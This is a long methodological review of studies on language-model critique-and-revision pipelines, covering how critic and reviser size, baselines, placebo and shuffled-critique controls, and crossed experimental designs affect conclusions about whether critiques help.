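| Source of feedback | Rating of feedback (1–10) | Corrections by InternLM2-20B | Corrections by Llama2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 2.24 | 7.15% | 5.33% |
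| InternLM2-20B | 7.53 | 10.33% | 12.47% |
| Human-annotated | 8.00 | 50.50% | 42.34% |

The order is the same in all three columns, and the researchers conclude that their ratings reflect how useful a critique is. But the differences in rating don't match the differences in correct revisions. Between the first two sources, the rating rises by more than five points, while the share of correct revisions rises by only 3 to 7 percentage points. Between the last two, the rating rises by half a point and the share of correct revisions by 30 to 40 percentage points.

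The difference probably comes from how the researchers made the human-annotated feedback. GPT-4 drafted it with access to the correct answers, and human annotators then edited the drafts. The revisers may therefore have copied answers from the feedback. The grading scheme also fixes the reference feedback at 8, so its rating of 8.00 wasn't measured. That leaves only the comparison between two model critics, where the critic with the better rating also led to better corrections.

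Lan and colleagues also included a true no-critique baseline, which they call empty feedback. Averaged over the models they evaluated, the results were:

| | Mathematics and code (% correct) | Other tasks (score out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 14.44 | 5.16 |
| Model's own feedback | 13.01 | 5.48 |
| Human-annotated feedback | 43.66 | 7.12 |

The critique effect of the models' own feedback was therefore −1.43 percentage points on mathematics and code and +0.32 points on the other tasks (translation, chat, question answering, summarising and avoiding harmful replies). The loss on mathematics and code agrees with what Ke and colleagues found for reasoning. The gain on the other tasks is less certain because GPT-4 graded them.

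### Recent tests

Later work has tested whether a successful correction indicates a good critique. *Critique-RL* (2025), which trains a critic to work with a separate reviser, took 600 critiques that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. GPT-4o, given the correct answers and solutions as references, rated 93.3% of the critiques high-quality and judged that 96.2% gave the right verdict on the answer. The remaining 3.8%, about 23 critiques, misjudged the answer, but the reviser still corrected it.

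This is encouraging for closed-loop evaluation, since verdict checking let through a much larger share of poor critiques in Tang and colleagues' study. But the sample contains only successes, so it can't show how many good critiques failed because the reviser couldn't use them. It also leaves out right answers that stayed right, where a critic may have approved the work for bad reasons. The critic had also been trained to produce helpful critiques, so an untrained critic's successes might more often be accidents.

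*ToolRM* (2025) applies the test to function calling, in which a model has to call a piece of software with the right inputs. A small Qwen3 model made the calls, a critic commented on them, and the same Qwen3 model revised them. Accuracy was 11.4 points higher with the trained critic's comments than without a critic, but the untrained version of the same critic accounted for 9.4 of those points and training added only 2.0. The critic was a "thinking" model, which reasons at length before it answers, while the reviser was not. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from having a better reasoner look at the problem, whatever form its comments took. Training did shorten the critic's average output, from 3,211 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to 1,111.

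The most recent of these tests is in *EnGRICH*, published in October 2026. Its critics are small models with 4 or 12 billion parameters, trained to compare two answers, write a critique of both and pick the better one. The revisers are two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Ministral3-14B. The tasks are 500 mathematics problems, 164 programming problems and 500 difficult general requests. For each task, the procedure runs as follows:

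1. The reviser model writes eight answers.
2. The critic compares them in a knockout tournament and selects a winner and a runner-up.
3. The critic writes a critique of these two answers.
4. The reviser reads both answers and the critique, and produces one final answer.

The instructions for the last step are unusually strict. The reviser may not solve the problem again and may change only what the critique calls for. If the critique calls for no change, the reviser must return the preferred answer unchanged. These rules guard against re-solving more directly than RealCritic's do, but the reviser can follow all of them and still just return the better of the two answers.

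The researchers then subtract the score of a single direct answer by the same model. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model answers 70 of 100 problems correctly at the first attempt, the tournament winners are right on 76, and editing raises this to 77. The procedure would get credit for seven points, of which the critique and editing contributed one. Scoring the tournament winners before editing would separate the tournament's contribution from that of the critique and editing.

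The critic trained with EnGRICH produced larger gains than three critics trained by other methods. All four worked from the same eight answers, but each selected its own pair. The comparison is therefore fair for the complete procedures, but it doesn't show whether the EnGRICH critic wrote more useful critiques or was just better at choosing answers. For the general requests, GPT-5.5 compared each final answer with a fixed reference answer in both orders, which controls for a preference for whichever answer comes first but not for a preference for longer answers.

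None of these studies covers the strongest models of 2026. RealCritic's six models all date from 2024, and the recent tests use small or medium-sized ones. Running RealCritic on current models would be easy but might reveal little, because they can solve nearly all problems like those in GSM8K and MATH directly. A model that gets 99% right on its own can also score about 99% on supplied solutions by ignoring them and solving the problems itself. Two such models would get similar scores even if one wrote useless critiques. To rank strong critics, a benchmark needs either problems they can't already solve or a reviser that needs the critique to solve them.

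## Experiments that vary the critic or the reviser alone

Researchers can separate the critic's contribution from the reviser's by giving one reviser the same originals with critiques from different critics, as Ke and colleagues did with ChatGPT as the reviser. Researchers can also give the same originals and critiques to different revisers.

Researchers who keep the reviser fixed can rank critics without a no-critique baseline, but to compare revisers they need a baseline for each one. If a large reviser scores ten points higher than a small one with the same critiques, it may have used them better, or it may just be ten points better at revising without them.

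### Changing one model's size at a time

*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, released in August 2026, applies this design to the author as well as the critic and the reviser. The researchers used six sizes of the model Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion. They put a large model in two of the three roles and tried each size in the remaining one. There were five tasks, with 320 to 500 items each:

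- **Meeting Planning:** write an itinerary for meeting several people at set places and times. An itinerary that breaks any constraint scores zero.
- **CNN/DailyMail:** summarise a news article. The score is the share of the reference highlights that the summary covers.
- **ZebraLogic:** work out from clues who lives in which house and what they own. The score is the share of correct cells in the grid.
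- **PIE:** make a program faster without changing what it does. The score is the share of programs that are both correct and faster.
- **CollaboSentGen:** write the missing sentence of a short story from keywords. GPT-4 rates how well it fits.

The table shows the difference in final score between the worst and best model sizes when the researchers changed the model size in one role and kept the largest model in the other two.

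| Task | Qwen3 author | Qwen3 critic | Qwen3 reviser | Gemma author | Gemma critic | Gemma reviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting Planning | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 | 25.1 | 6.3 | 16.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 27.6 | 5.8 | 17.5 |
| PIE | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 | 37.5 | 5.0 | 17.0 |
| CollaboSentGen | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

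The critic's size mattered least on every task in both families. But the other columns measure more than the use of critiques. A better author raises the final score even if the revision adds nothing, and a better reviser may not need a critique.

The researchers also compared the smallest Qwen3 critic with no critic at all. Adding it raised the final score by 3.7 to 11.1 points on average, depending on the task and on whether they were varying the author or the reviser. They conclude that the critic's size has very little effect on performance, but that even a tiny critic is worth having.

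That conclusion fits some tasks better than others. On Meeting Planning, the small critic added about 10 points, and the gap between the best and worst critic sizes was 9. On CNN/DailyMail, the small critic added about 5 points and the gap was 8. The choice of critic therefore mattered about as much on these tasks as having a critic at all. On the other three tasks it mattered half as much or less. (The comparison is rough, because the gains are averages over several sizes of author or reviser.)

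To see why larger critics helped so little, the researchers rated samples of critiques from the 0.6B and 32B critics on a five-point scale, on which any critique that didn't mislead scored at least 3. On ZebraLogic, 64% of the small critic's critiques scored at least 3, compared with 70% of the large critic's. The large critic's main advantage was finding more of the errors. In one itinerary, a meeting with Ronald lasted 60 minutes instead of the required 75, and a meeting with Nancy began before she was free. The small critic pointed out only the short meeting and scored 4, while the large critic pointed out both errors and scored 5.

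The difference could determine whether the itinerary scores above zero, because a revision that still has Nancy at the wrong time gets no points. A reviser given the small critic's advice can succeed only if it also corrects Nancy's meeting, either by noticing the clash itself or by luck.

### When the reviser is too small

Small revisers often made the answers worse. With the 32B model as author and critic, the revised answers scored below the originals in 12 of the 30 combinations of task and reviser size. The same happened in 8 of 20 combinations with Gemma.

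The researchers examined 50 cases in which the 0.6B reviser had spoiled an answer and the 32B reviser, given the same critique, had done better. In 41 of them, the critique wasn't misleading, but the small reviser had changed parts of the answer that were already correct. In the other nine, the small reviser followed a misleading critique that the large one ignored.

The critiques can't be blamed for all this damage. Averaged over reviser sizes, revisions made with the 0.6B critic's advice scored higher than revisions made without advice. Some small revisers may therefore have a negative revision gain but a positive critique effect, because they would have done more damage on their own. The published averages don't show whether this holds for the smallest revisers.

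### Better ratings without more uptake

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, also from August 2026, contains a similar comparison that measures uptake as well as scores. It uses 1,000 writing tasks from the WritingBench benchmark. One model judge rated each critique without seeing the revision, another rated uptake, meaning how fully the reviser had carried out the critique, and a separate evaluator scored the writing. The table gives the change from a smaller model to a larger one, with all scores on a ten-point scale.

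| Change | Comparisons | Critique rating | Uptake | Revision gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic, same reviser | 5 | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| Larger reviser, same critique | 4 | no change | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

A larger critic added 0.09 to the revision gain on average, and a larger reviser added 0.39. Larger critics got better ratings in every comparison, but uptake barely rose in three comparisons and fell in the other two. The researchers conclude that a critique's usefulness depends on the reviser.

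The larger critics were only slightly better, though. Moving from an 8B Qwen3 critic to a 32B one raised the rating by less than 0.2 points out of ten and the revision gain by less than 0.1. Moving from an 8B Llama critic to a 70B one raised the rating by about 0.33 and the gain by about 0.14. Five comparisons are too few to establish a trend, but these results are what one would expect if better critiques help and larger models often fail to write much better ones.

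The advantage of larger revisers is also hard to interpret, because the comparison doesn't measure what they would have done without a critique. The uptake score doesn't solve this problem, because the judge may credit a strong reviser with following the critic's advice to add a rival to the story even if it would have added one anyway.

### Replacing a model's feedback on its own code

An older experiment made much bigger changes to the feedback. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) studied models that repair their own Python programs. A model writes a program and a computer runs it against tests. If a test fails, a model explains what went wrong and the original model tries to fix the program. The tests have already shown that the program is wrong, so the critic only has to explain why, and the reviser has no correct programs to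 break.

The models were poor at explaining their own mistakes. Repairing programs often did little better than using the same number of attempts to write new ones, and sometimes did worse. The researchers then gave each model feedback from a stronger one. Code Llama received it from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 received it from GPT-4. In every pairing, the weaker model did better with this feedback than with its own, and better than when it wrote new programs. Part of the improvement may come from separating the explanation from the repair, since a model using its own feedback wrote both in a single response.

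The researchers tested human feedback with GPT-4, the strongest of the models at the time. Sixteen programmers wrote feedback on 40 programs that had failed their tests, with two people assigned to each program. GPT-4 then made 25 repair attempts from each piece of human feedback, and 25 from each of two pieces of its own feedback per program.

| Problem difficulty | Repairs that passed with GPT-4's feedback | Repairs that passed with human feedback |
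|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Only 2 of the programmers' 80 comments included pseudocode or Python beyond single expressions, so GPT-4 rarely had code to copy. However, the comments were more often accurate than GPT-4's own explanations. On a quick reading, Olausson and colleagues judged 7 of the programmers' comments wrong, compared with 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations.

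That difference could account for almost the whole gap. If wrong explanations never led to a successful repair, then accurate ones led to success about 56% of the time when GPT-4 wrote them (33.3% divided by 48/80) and 58% when a person did (52.6% divided by 73/80). This calculation is rough, because a reviser can sometimes succeed despite a wrong explanation and GPT-4 was probably accurate more often on the easier programs.

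### Does the critic hardly matter?

In the repair experiment, the reviser stayed the same and better feedback raised its fix rate by 19 percentage points. The two studies from 2026 found only small differences between critics, but these have other possible explanations, so the two studies alone are not a good reason to use the cheapest critic available.

One possible explanation is that a strong reviser finds the flaws itself and ignores bad advice, as the 32B Qwen3 reviser did in the nine cases with misleading critiques, which leaves even a good critic little to add. The choice of problems made this more likely. The researchers limited Meeting Planning and ZebraLogic to easier items because their largest model struggled with the hardest ones, and a 32B reviser can often spot the error in an easy problem unaided. However, they saw the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 14B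 and 8B models in the two fixed roles, so the strength of the 32B reviser can't be the full explanation.

The WritingBench results weakly support this idea. Replacing an 8B critic with a 32B one added 0.06 to the gain of a 4B reviser and 0.09 to that of an 8B reviser, but only 0.02 to that of a 32B reviser. However, the differences are tiny, and each reviser revised its own drafts, so the 32B reviser also started from better ones.

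Another explanation is that a critic's size is a poor guide to the quality of its critiques. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) kept both models the same and changed only which critique the reviser saw. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, answered hard science questions from GPQA Diamond up to 16 times each. A model about a quarter of its size critiqued every answer, and Phi-4 revised its answers. The researchers then picked one critique per question and had Phi-4 use it to revise all its answers to that question.

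In one experiment, Phi-4 received critiques picked in three ways. The "best" critique was one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, where such a critique existed. The "worst" had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the third was random. With 16 attempts, Phi-4 got at least one right answer on 92.4% of the questions with the best critiques, 87.4% with random ones and 83.3% with the worst. With 16 fresh answers and no critique, it got at least one right on 83.8%.

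Choosing among critiques from one small model therefore made a difference of about nine points. This probably overstates what anyone could gain in practice, because the researchers used the answer key to choose the critiques. A critique that has already worked on a question will often work on it again, and it may contain the answer.

Jin and colleagues found a smaller gap of three points on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but that result is less reliable. When the model makes only one attempt, there is only one critique to choose from, so the best and worst conditions should score about the same, yet they differed by 5.5 points.

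Other comparisons with a fixed reviser also suggest that critique quality matters. In *The Critique of Critique*, GPT-4 revised answers using critiques that an automatic scoring method had rated higher or lower, and the revisions based on higher-rated critiques won significantly more often. Of Lan and colleagues' two model critics, discussed earlier, the higher-rated one also led to better corrections. On WritingBench, an 8B critic trained for one reviser had a critique effect of 1.81 points out of 100, compared with 0.52 for the untrained 120B critic mentioned earlier.

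The same judgement can be more or less useful depending on how the critic puts it. Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback as an Interface*, had models revise translations of parliamentary speeches. They had another model rewrite each of 29,400 pieces of feedback in a short version and a detailed one, both meant to keep the same score, main issue and recommendation. One short version listed two mistranslated phrases with a request that the translator revise them. The detailed version added what the translation got right and how each phrase differed from the German.

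Short feedback led to better translations than detailed feedback for all seven translators in all six translation directions. On an automatic measure of translation quality, the average was 83.3 out of 100 with short feedback and 80.7 with detailed feedback. Larger critics tend to find more errors and ask for more extensive changes, so revisers may not benefit from some of what these critics find. No human judges checked the translations, and the finding may not apply to other tasks.

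### Testing every critic with every reviser

Experiments that change one role at a time can also miss cases where a critic that is better for one reviser is worse for another, which statisticians call an interaction. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a historical review, traces the standard way of testing for interactions to the statistician Ronald Fisher. He argued that to find out whether treatment A works differently alongside treatment B, researchers must test A "both in the presence and in the absence of B".

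The thorough and modest critics invented earlier show what can go wrong. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each pair fixes.

| | Weak reviser | Strong reviser | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough critic | 20.0% | 64.8% | 42.4% |
| Modest critic | 40.5% | 40.5% | 40.5% |

A researcher who tested only the weak reviser would find the modest critic better by 20.5 points, while one who tested only the strong reviser would find the thorough critic better by 24.3. Averaged over both revisers, the critics differ by just 1.9 points, which hides how much the choice of critic matters for each reviser.

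A fully crossed experiment would avoid this mistake. It would start from a single set of originals, preferably by authors who play no other part. Every critic would critique every original. Every reviser would then revise each original once with each critique and once without any, and a judge would score the results without knowing who had produced them. If s(A,1) is the average score when reviser 1 uses critic A's critiques, the interaction between two critics and two revisers is:

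[s(A,1) − s(B,1)] − [s(A,2) − s(B,2)]

This is zero when critic A's advantage over critic B is the same for both revisers. The no-critique scores cancel out of the formula, but without them researchers can't tell whether either critic helps at all.

No published study seems to meet this description in full. Six critic sizes and six reviser sizes of Qwen3 make 36 possible pairs. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* tests 16 of them with the 32B author, including every reviser size with both the largest and the smallest critic. Those results could show whether small revisers benefit less than large ones from a bigger critic, but for the smallest critic the paper reports only the average gain over no critique.

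*Cross-Refine* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024), an early crossed experiment, tested all nine pairs of three critics and three revisers. Qwen2-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B wrote explanations for answers and revised them with critiques from each of the three models. On HealthFC, a set of medical claims to check, the best critic depended on the reviser. Replacing Qwen2's critiques with Llama3's lowered the score of Qwen2's revisions by 0.52 and raised the score of Llama3's revisions by 0.54, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures similarity to human explanations.

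Wang and colleagues suggest that general-purpose models lack the medical knowledge to critique each other's outputs well. But Llama3's critiques also gave Mixtral its best result, which doesn't fit that explanation. The reversal between Qwen2 and Llama3 was also absent from the other two datasets, where the same change of critic lowered both models' scores on one and raised both on the other. Each critic also supplied a rewritten explanation, so the scores partly reflect the critic's own ability to explain the answer.

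The translation study by Liu and colleagues comes closest to the full design. It pairs seven critics with seven revisers in six translation directions. Each reviser revised its own translations of 1,000 sentences per direction. The table gives average quality scores out of 100. For the last column, the researchers looked at the results and chose the best critic other than the reviser in each direction.

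| Reviser | Original | With its own critiques | Average over all seven critics | With the best other critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 79.26 | 75.16 | 78.47 | 80.53 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 83.56 | 80.70 | 81.86 | 83.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.66 | 81.89 | 82.52 | 83.70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.76 | 82.49 | 83.15 | 84.06 |
| Gemma3-12B | 84.84 | 82.72 | 82.68 | 84.08 |
| Gemma3-27B | 85.60 | 83.47 | 83.41 | 84.06 |
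| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.55 | 83.39 | 82.85 | 83.61 |

The choice of critic mattered most for the weakest translator, Mistral-7B. The best other critic beat the average critic by 2.06 points for Mistral-7B, but by only 0.65 for Gemma3-27B. This may be because strong revisers depend less on the critic. But each model revised its own translations, so the difference could also arise because Mistral's had more faults to fix.

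Most of these critiques did harm. Average quality fell from 83.46 to 82.13 after revision, while a second pass without feedback raised it by 0.39 points on a smaller sample. The harm may be partly due to the critics' prompt, which requested only a score. The researchers passed on whatever explanation the critic happened to add, so the study is weak evidence about critics asked to give useful advice. They show results for individual pairs only as coloured grids and report no test for interaction, but they plan to release the translations, feedback and scoring scripts needed for one.

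## Controls for whether the critique's content mattered

A critique may improve a revision even if its content matters little, because any critique might prompt the reviser to try harder. Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients improve after taking any pill, so they give some patients a placebo. A few researchers have now tested critiques the same way, by giving some revisers a placebo critique.

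### What each control rules out

The reviser might correct the author's answer of 35 for 52 − 27 after reading a critique about borrowing a ten. Four controls test explanations for the correction other than the critique's content.

| Control | What happens instead | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain second pass | The reviser looks at 35 again without a critique | The reviser would have found the mistake anyway |
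| Generic critique | The reviser reads "Make sure your answer is correct and clear" | Any request for improvement would have worked |
| Shuffled critique | The reviser reads a critique of another problem, such as "You forgot to convert hours into minutes" | Any text in this critic's usual style would have worked |
| Fresh sampling at equal cost | The author ignores 35 and solves the problem again, as often as the budget for critique and revision allows | The same computing time would have done as much good without a critique |

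A shuffled critique, meaning one written for a different answer, is the strictest test of content because it keeps the critic's tone, length and habitual advice. But it can also mislead the reviser. If matched critiques beat shuffled ones, either the matched critiques helped or the shuffled ones did damage, and researchers need a control in which the reviser tries again without a critique to tell which. Shuffling also mixes up the verdicts, since a right answer may receive a critique that calls it wrong. Swapping critiques only between answers with the same verdict would avoid this and test the critique's analysis separately from its verdict.

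When the control is fresh sampling, the result depends on how researchers score the extra attempts. A model that succeeds on 30% of its attempts at every task will also average 30% over eight attempts. But if the attempts are independent, at least one of the eight will succeed on 94% of tasks. Resampling is therefore a strong alternative to critique only when researchers can reliably pick the best attempt, because averaging the attempts doesn't raise the score.

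### Early comparisons

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, a 2022 OpenAI paper, included two of these controls. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage. In the paper's example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique is that the setting is a video game, and the revision adds that the kingdom is in Minecraft. The researchers trained their models on human demonstrations of revising both with and without a critique, so the models were prepared for the control task too.

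Larger models improved their summaries both with and without a critique, while the smallest barely improved theirs. Revising with a critique seemed to beat revising directly, without one, but only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. That comparison favours the critique, because the model had several chances to write a good critique and only one to write a good direct revision. Making eight direct revisions and keeping the one the model rated best may have outperformed revision with critiques. Writing eight new summaries and keeping the best was also competitive with revision with critiques, and took roughly as much compute as selecting among critiques.

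The researchers describe these results as somewhat noisy. The results support the conclusion that a well-chosen critique helps a large model revise, but not the stronger conclusion that writing critiques is the best use of the computing time. Much of the advantage may come from choosing among several candidates, which works for summaries as well as critiques.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) made a similar comparison while training a model to give less harmful responses. The model normally criticised its own response before revising it, and the researchers also tested revision without the criticism. A preference model, which predicts the responses people would prefer, scored the revisions for harmlessness. Critiques led to better scores in small models but made no noticeable difference in large ones.

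The researchers also read samples from their 52-billion-parameter model. Some critiques were reasonable, but many were inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally more harmless than the original responses, so the model apparently didn't need an accurate critique to write a safer response. The researchers kept the critique step anyway because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent and help it uncover subtler harms.

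*RL4F* (2023) overstates these findings by citing both papers as showing that the largest models do better when they revise directly than when they use their own critiques. *Constitutional AI* reports no noticeable difference for large models, and the OpenAI paper reports only a possible advantage for direct revision when the model could choose among eight attempts.

### Giving the reviser another response's critique

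Both early papers compared critiques with no critique, so neither could separate the effect of a critique's content from the effect of receiving any critique at all. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* separates the two effects by using generic and shuffled critiques. Qwen3-8B revised the same WritingBench drafts, which averaged 72.33 out of 100, under each condition below. The prompt, settings and evaluator stayed the same, and the researchers counted every revision, including those that made the draft worse.

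| What the reviser received | Score after revision | Revision gain |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 73.30 | +0.97 |
| Generic critique | 73.34 | +1.01 |
| Trained critic's critique of another response | 72.88 | +0.55 |
| Untrained 120B critic's critique | 73.82 | +1.49 |
| Trained 8B critic's critique of this response | 75.11 | +2.78 |

The generic critique was one fixed text that asked for improvements in qualities such as correctness, clarity and relevance. Revising with it gave almost no improvement over a second pass without a critique. For the shuffled condition, the researchers randomly reassigned the trained critic's critiques so that each response received one written for a different response, possibly on an unrelated topic.

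The gain of 2.78 with matched critiques breaks down into 0.97 from a second pass, 0.04 more from a general request to improve the work, and 1.77 more from a critique of the response being revised. The difference between matched and shuffled critiques is larger, at 2.23. But the reviser did worse with shuffled critiques than with none, so part of that difference probably reflects harm from irrelevant advice, and 1.77 is a better estimate of what the content added.

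The shuffled condition also helps test whether the trained critic learned to ask for longer or more elaborate writing because the evaluator scores it higher. If it had, its critiques of other responses would often make the same request. Those critiques produced the smallest gain in the table, which is evidence against this explanation. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a reviser that notices an obvious mismatch may ignore the whole critique, including the advice that would have raised the score.

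The untrained critic, with 120 billion parameters, did much worse. Its critiques led to a gain only 0.48 higher than the generic text did. The generic text, a fixed request to improve the work, therefore achieved about two thirds as much as detailed feedback from a model 15 times the reviser's size. The researchers didn't shuffle this critic's critiques, so it is unclear whether the 0.48 came from their specific content.

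The paper gives no error bars for these comparisons. In its main experiments, scores on the same benchmark typically had a standard deviation of about 0.1 between runs. If that holds here, the 0.04 is indistinguishable from zero, while the 0.48 and the 1.77 are probably more than random variation. The 1.77 shows that content can matter a good deal, but all these figures come from one reviser on one benchmark with a model as judge, so they don't show how often it does.

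### A placebo test with small code models

İşcan found no such advantage in a July 2026 study of code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. He preregistered the comparisons and the rules for interpreting them. The main test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 40 hard programming tasks. The model made four attempts at each task in each condition, and a task counted as solved if at least one program passed the public tests.

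In the main condition, a learned controller used errors from the model's failed programs to write a repair prompt. The placebo prompt kept the same task and layout but replaced the error details with uninformative text. The model solved 12 tasks with the placebo and 10 with the real error details.

İşcan also tried putting the information into the model's weights. He trained one small add-on to the model on 1,964 examples that paired tasks and failing programs with their real errors, and another on examples with the same errors assigned to the wrong tasks. The model solved eight tasks with the first add-on, ten with the second and eight without an add-on.

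If the two prompts were equally good, chance alone would give the placebo its two-task lead, or a larger one, at least a quarter of the time, so the result doesn't show that real information is useless or harmful. The study could reliably detect only large effects, and its rules required the real content to beat the placebo by at least five tasks. İşcan didn't test whether the two conditions were equivalent, and says the result shouldn't be taken to show that they are.

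Other limits make the result hard to generalise. A program can pass the public tests and still be wrong, and İşcan had planned to use the hidden tests only if the real content did well on the public ones. The models are very small by current standards, and the work has a single author. The "critique" is a compiled record of errors, whereas most studies in this field use an explanation written by a capable critic. A better explanation might have helped, or the tasks might have been too hard for this model whatever the prompt contained. Model size may have mattered more than anything in the prompt. As a rough comparison, İşcan reports that a 0.5-billion-parameter model solved 27.5% of tasks under at least one of several sampling settings, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 60%.

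In the first version of the placebo prompt, İşcan had removed the programming task along with the error information, so almost any feedback would have beaten it. He caught the mistake in a pilot and restored the task. Earlier in the project, a method for choosing between sampling settings had seemed to gain six percentage points. He withdrew that result after finding that the comparison was unfair, and the gain disappeared when both sides had the same number of attempts.

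### Guided retries against fresh attempts

*No More Stale Feedback*, the January 2026 paper with the WebShop result described earlier, reports the largest advantage for critiques. It introduces ECHO, which trains a critic together with the model that uses its critiques. To check that the gains didn't come from extra attempts alone, the researchers gave the model eight retries with critiques and eight without. The table shows the average change in reward from the first attempt in WebShop and in SciWorld, a simulator of scientific experiments.

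| Environment | Stage of training | Fresh attempts | Retries with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Early | +0.81 | +6.54 |
| WebShop | Middle | +0.59 | +5.42 |
| WebShop | Late | +0.23 | +7.54 |
| SciWorld | Early | +0.32 | +2.82 |
| SciWorld | Middle | +0.43 | +3.65 |
| SciWorld | Late | +0.34 | +3.78 |

The model did much better with critiques than without them at every stage. According to the paper's formulas, a guided retry starts from the task and the critique, without the first attempt. Both kinds of retry therefore start over, so the difference between them shouldn't include any benefit from having a draft to revise. In WebShop, the critic accounted for only about 3% of ECHO's training time.

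However, the researchers averaged the eight attempts. A model's fresh attempts should score about as well as its first one on average, so the gain from resampling was bound to be close to zero. The comparison shows that critiques improve the typical attempt, but not that they are a better use of the budget than making eight fresh attempts and keeping the best, the kind of control that did well in the OpenAI study.

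The critic saw the first attempt's official score and the scoring rules. Someone with the same access could instead have used the scores to pick the best fresh attempt. The critic's access also meant that its critiques gave the model information it otherwise lacked. For example, the critic wrote "none" if the attempt had full marks, so the model could tell from any other critique that its attempt had fallen short.

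It is also unclear how much the advice depended on the particular attempt. The researchers instructed the critic to give at most one or two high-level suggestions about general behaviour and not to refer to details of the attempt. Early in training, their model judge classed 62% of the WebShop critiques as coarse, general guidance, so a critique from another shopping task might have helped nearly as much. By late training only 9% were coarse, but without a shuffled control the benefit of more specific advice remains uncertain.

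The same judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked whether retries fixed the problem named in the critique. In WebShop, excluding unclear cases, the share of retries that did rose from 75% early in training to 94% midway and 95% late. Between the early and middle stages, however, the gain from retrying with a critique fell from 6.54 to 5.42. Following the advice more closely therefore didn't always bring a bigger improvement, perhaps because the model was improving and had fewer easy mistakes left to fix.

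### Why the results can all be true

Critiques help most when they contain something useful that the reviser doesn't already have. In the two 2022 studies, the models criticised their own work. Writing a critique may help a model detect a fault, but a large model that can identify a fault can often fix it without a written critique. By contrast, ECHO's critic had the score and the scoring rules, and the trained critic in the writing study had learned from many earlier revisions which advice its reviser could use.

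The reviser also has to be able to use the information. İşcan's model received facts about its errors, but it was small and had found the tasks hard. The smallest models in the OpenAI study barely improved their summaries with or without critiques. Perhaps a critique does little for a very weak reviser, helps a somewhat stronger one, and becomes unnecessary when the reviser can find the same faults itself. The results from *Constitutional AI* fit the second half of this pattern. But these studies use different tasks and scores, so the pattern is a guess until someone tests revisers of widely varying ability on the same tasks.

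How much the controls improve an output also depends on the task. Most essays have room for improvement, so a plain second pass or a general request can raise the score. A program graded on whether it passes its tests gets no credit for a partial repair. If a response is harmful, asking a capable model for a safer version may be enough. But an agent that has broken a scoring rule it can't see won't discover the rule by rereading its work.

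Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the controls. The OpenAI researchers let the model choose its best fresh summary, while the ECHO researchers averaged the fresh attempts. The same critic could look mediocre compared with the model's chosen best and excellent compared with the average. In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, even a tiny critic improved the final score compared with no critique, but a generic request to revise might have produced some of that improvement. None of the studies discussed here used all four controls on the same work.

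### Comparisons that don't isolate the content

*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents two further kinds of evidence that are easy to overinterpret. Its method, WebLoop, trains a single model to write a web page, critique it by reading the code, and revise it. Browser tests then check whether the page works. As a control, the researchers trained another copy of the model to write and revise pages without critiques.

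| Benchmark | Training | First draft | After revision | Revision gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebRise | Without critiques | 35.6 | 40.0 | +4.4 |
| WebRise | WebLoop | 39.1 | 41.5 | +2.4 |
| WebGen-Bench | Without critiques | 22.6 | 26.7 | +4.1 |
| WebGen-Bench | WebLoop | 34.2 | 38.9 | +4.7 |

WebLoop's final pages scored higher on both benchmarks than those of the model trained without critiques, which the researchers take as a sign that the learned critique adds value beyond a second pass. But WebLoop's first drafts were already better, by 3.5 and 11.6 points, which accounts for most of its final lead on WebGen-Bench and all of it on WebRise. On WebRise, the model trained without critiques improved its drafts more. This doesn't show that the critiques were useless, because better drafts may be harder to improve. To measure the effect of the critiques, the researchers would have to give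 WebLoop's own reviser the same drafts without them.

Another of their experiments comes closer. They combined critics from three points in training with authors and revisers from the same three points. For each author and reviser, critics from later in training led to better final pages. The critiques must therefore have made some difference. Later critics may have given better content, but they may also have learned a style that the reviser handles well.

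The other evidence is a correlation between critique length and the quality of the revised pages. When Meng and colleagues grouped WebLoop's critiques by length, the revised pages had an average WebRise score of 38.5 in the group with the shortest critiques and 54.0 in the group with the longest. This doesn't show that longer critiques help more, because these are final scores, not revision gains, and the pages that received long critiques may have been better to begin with.

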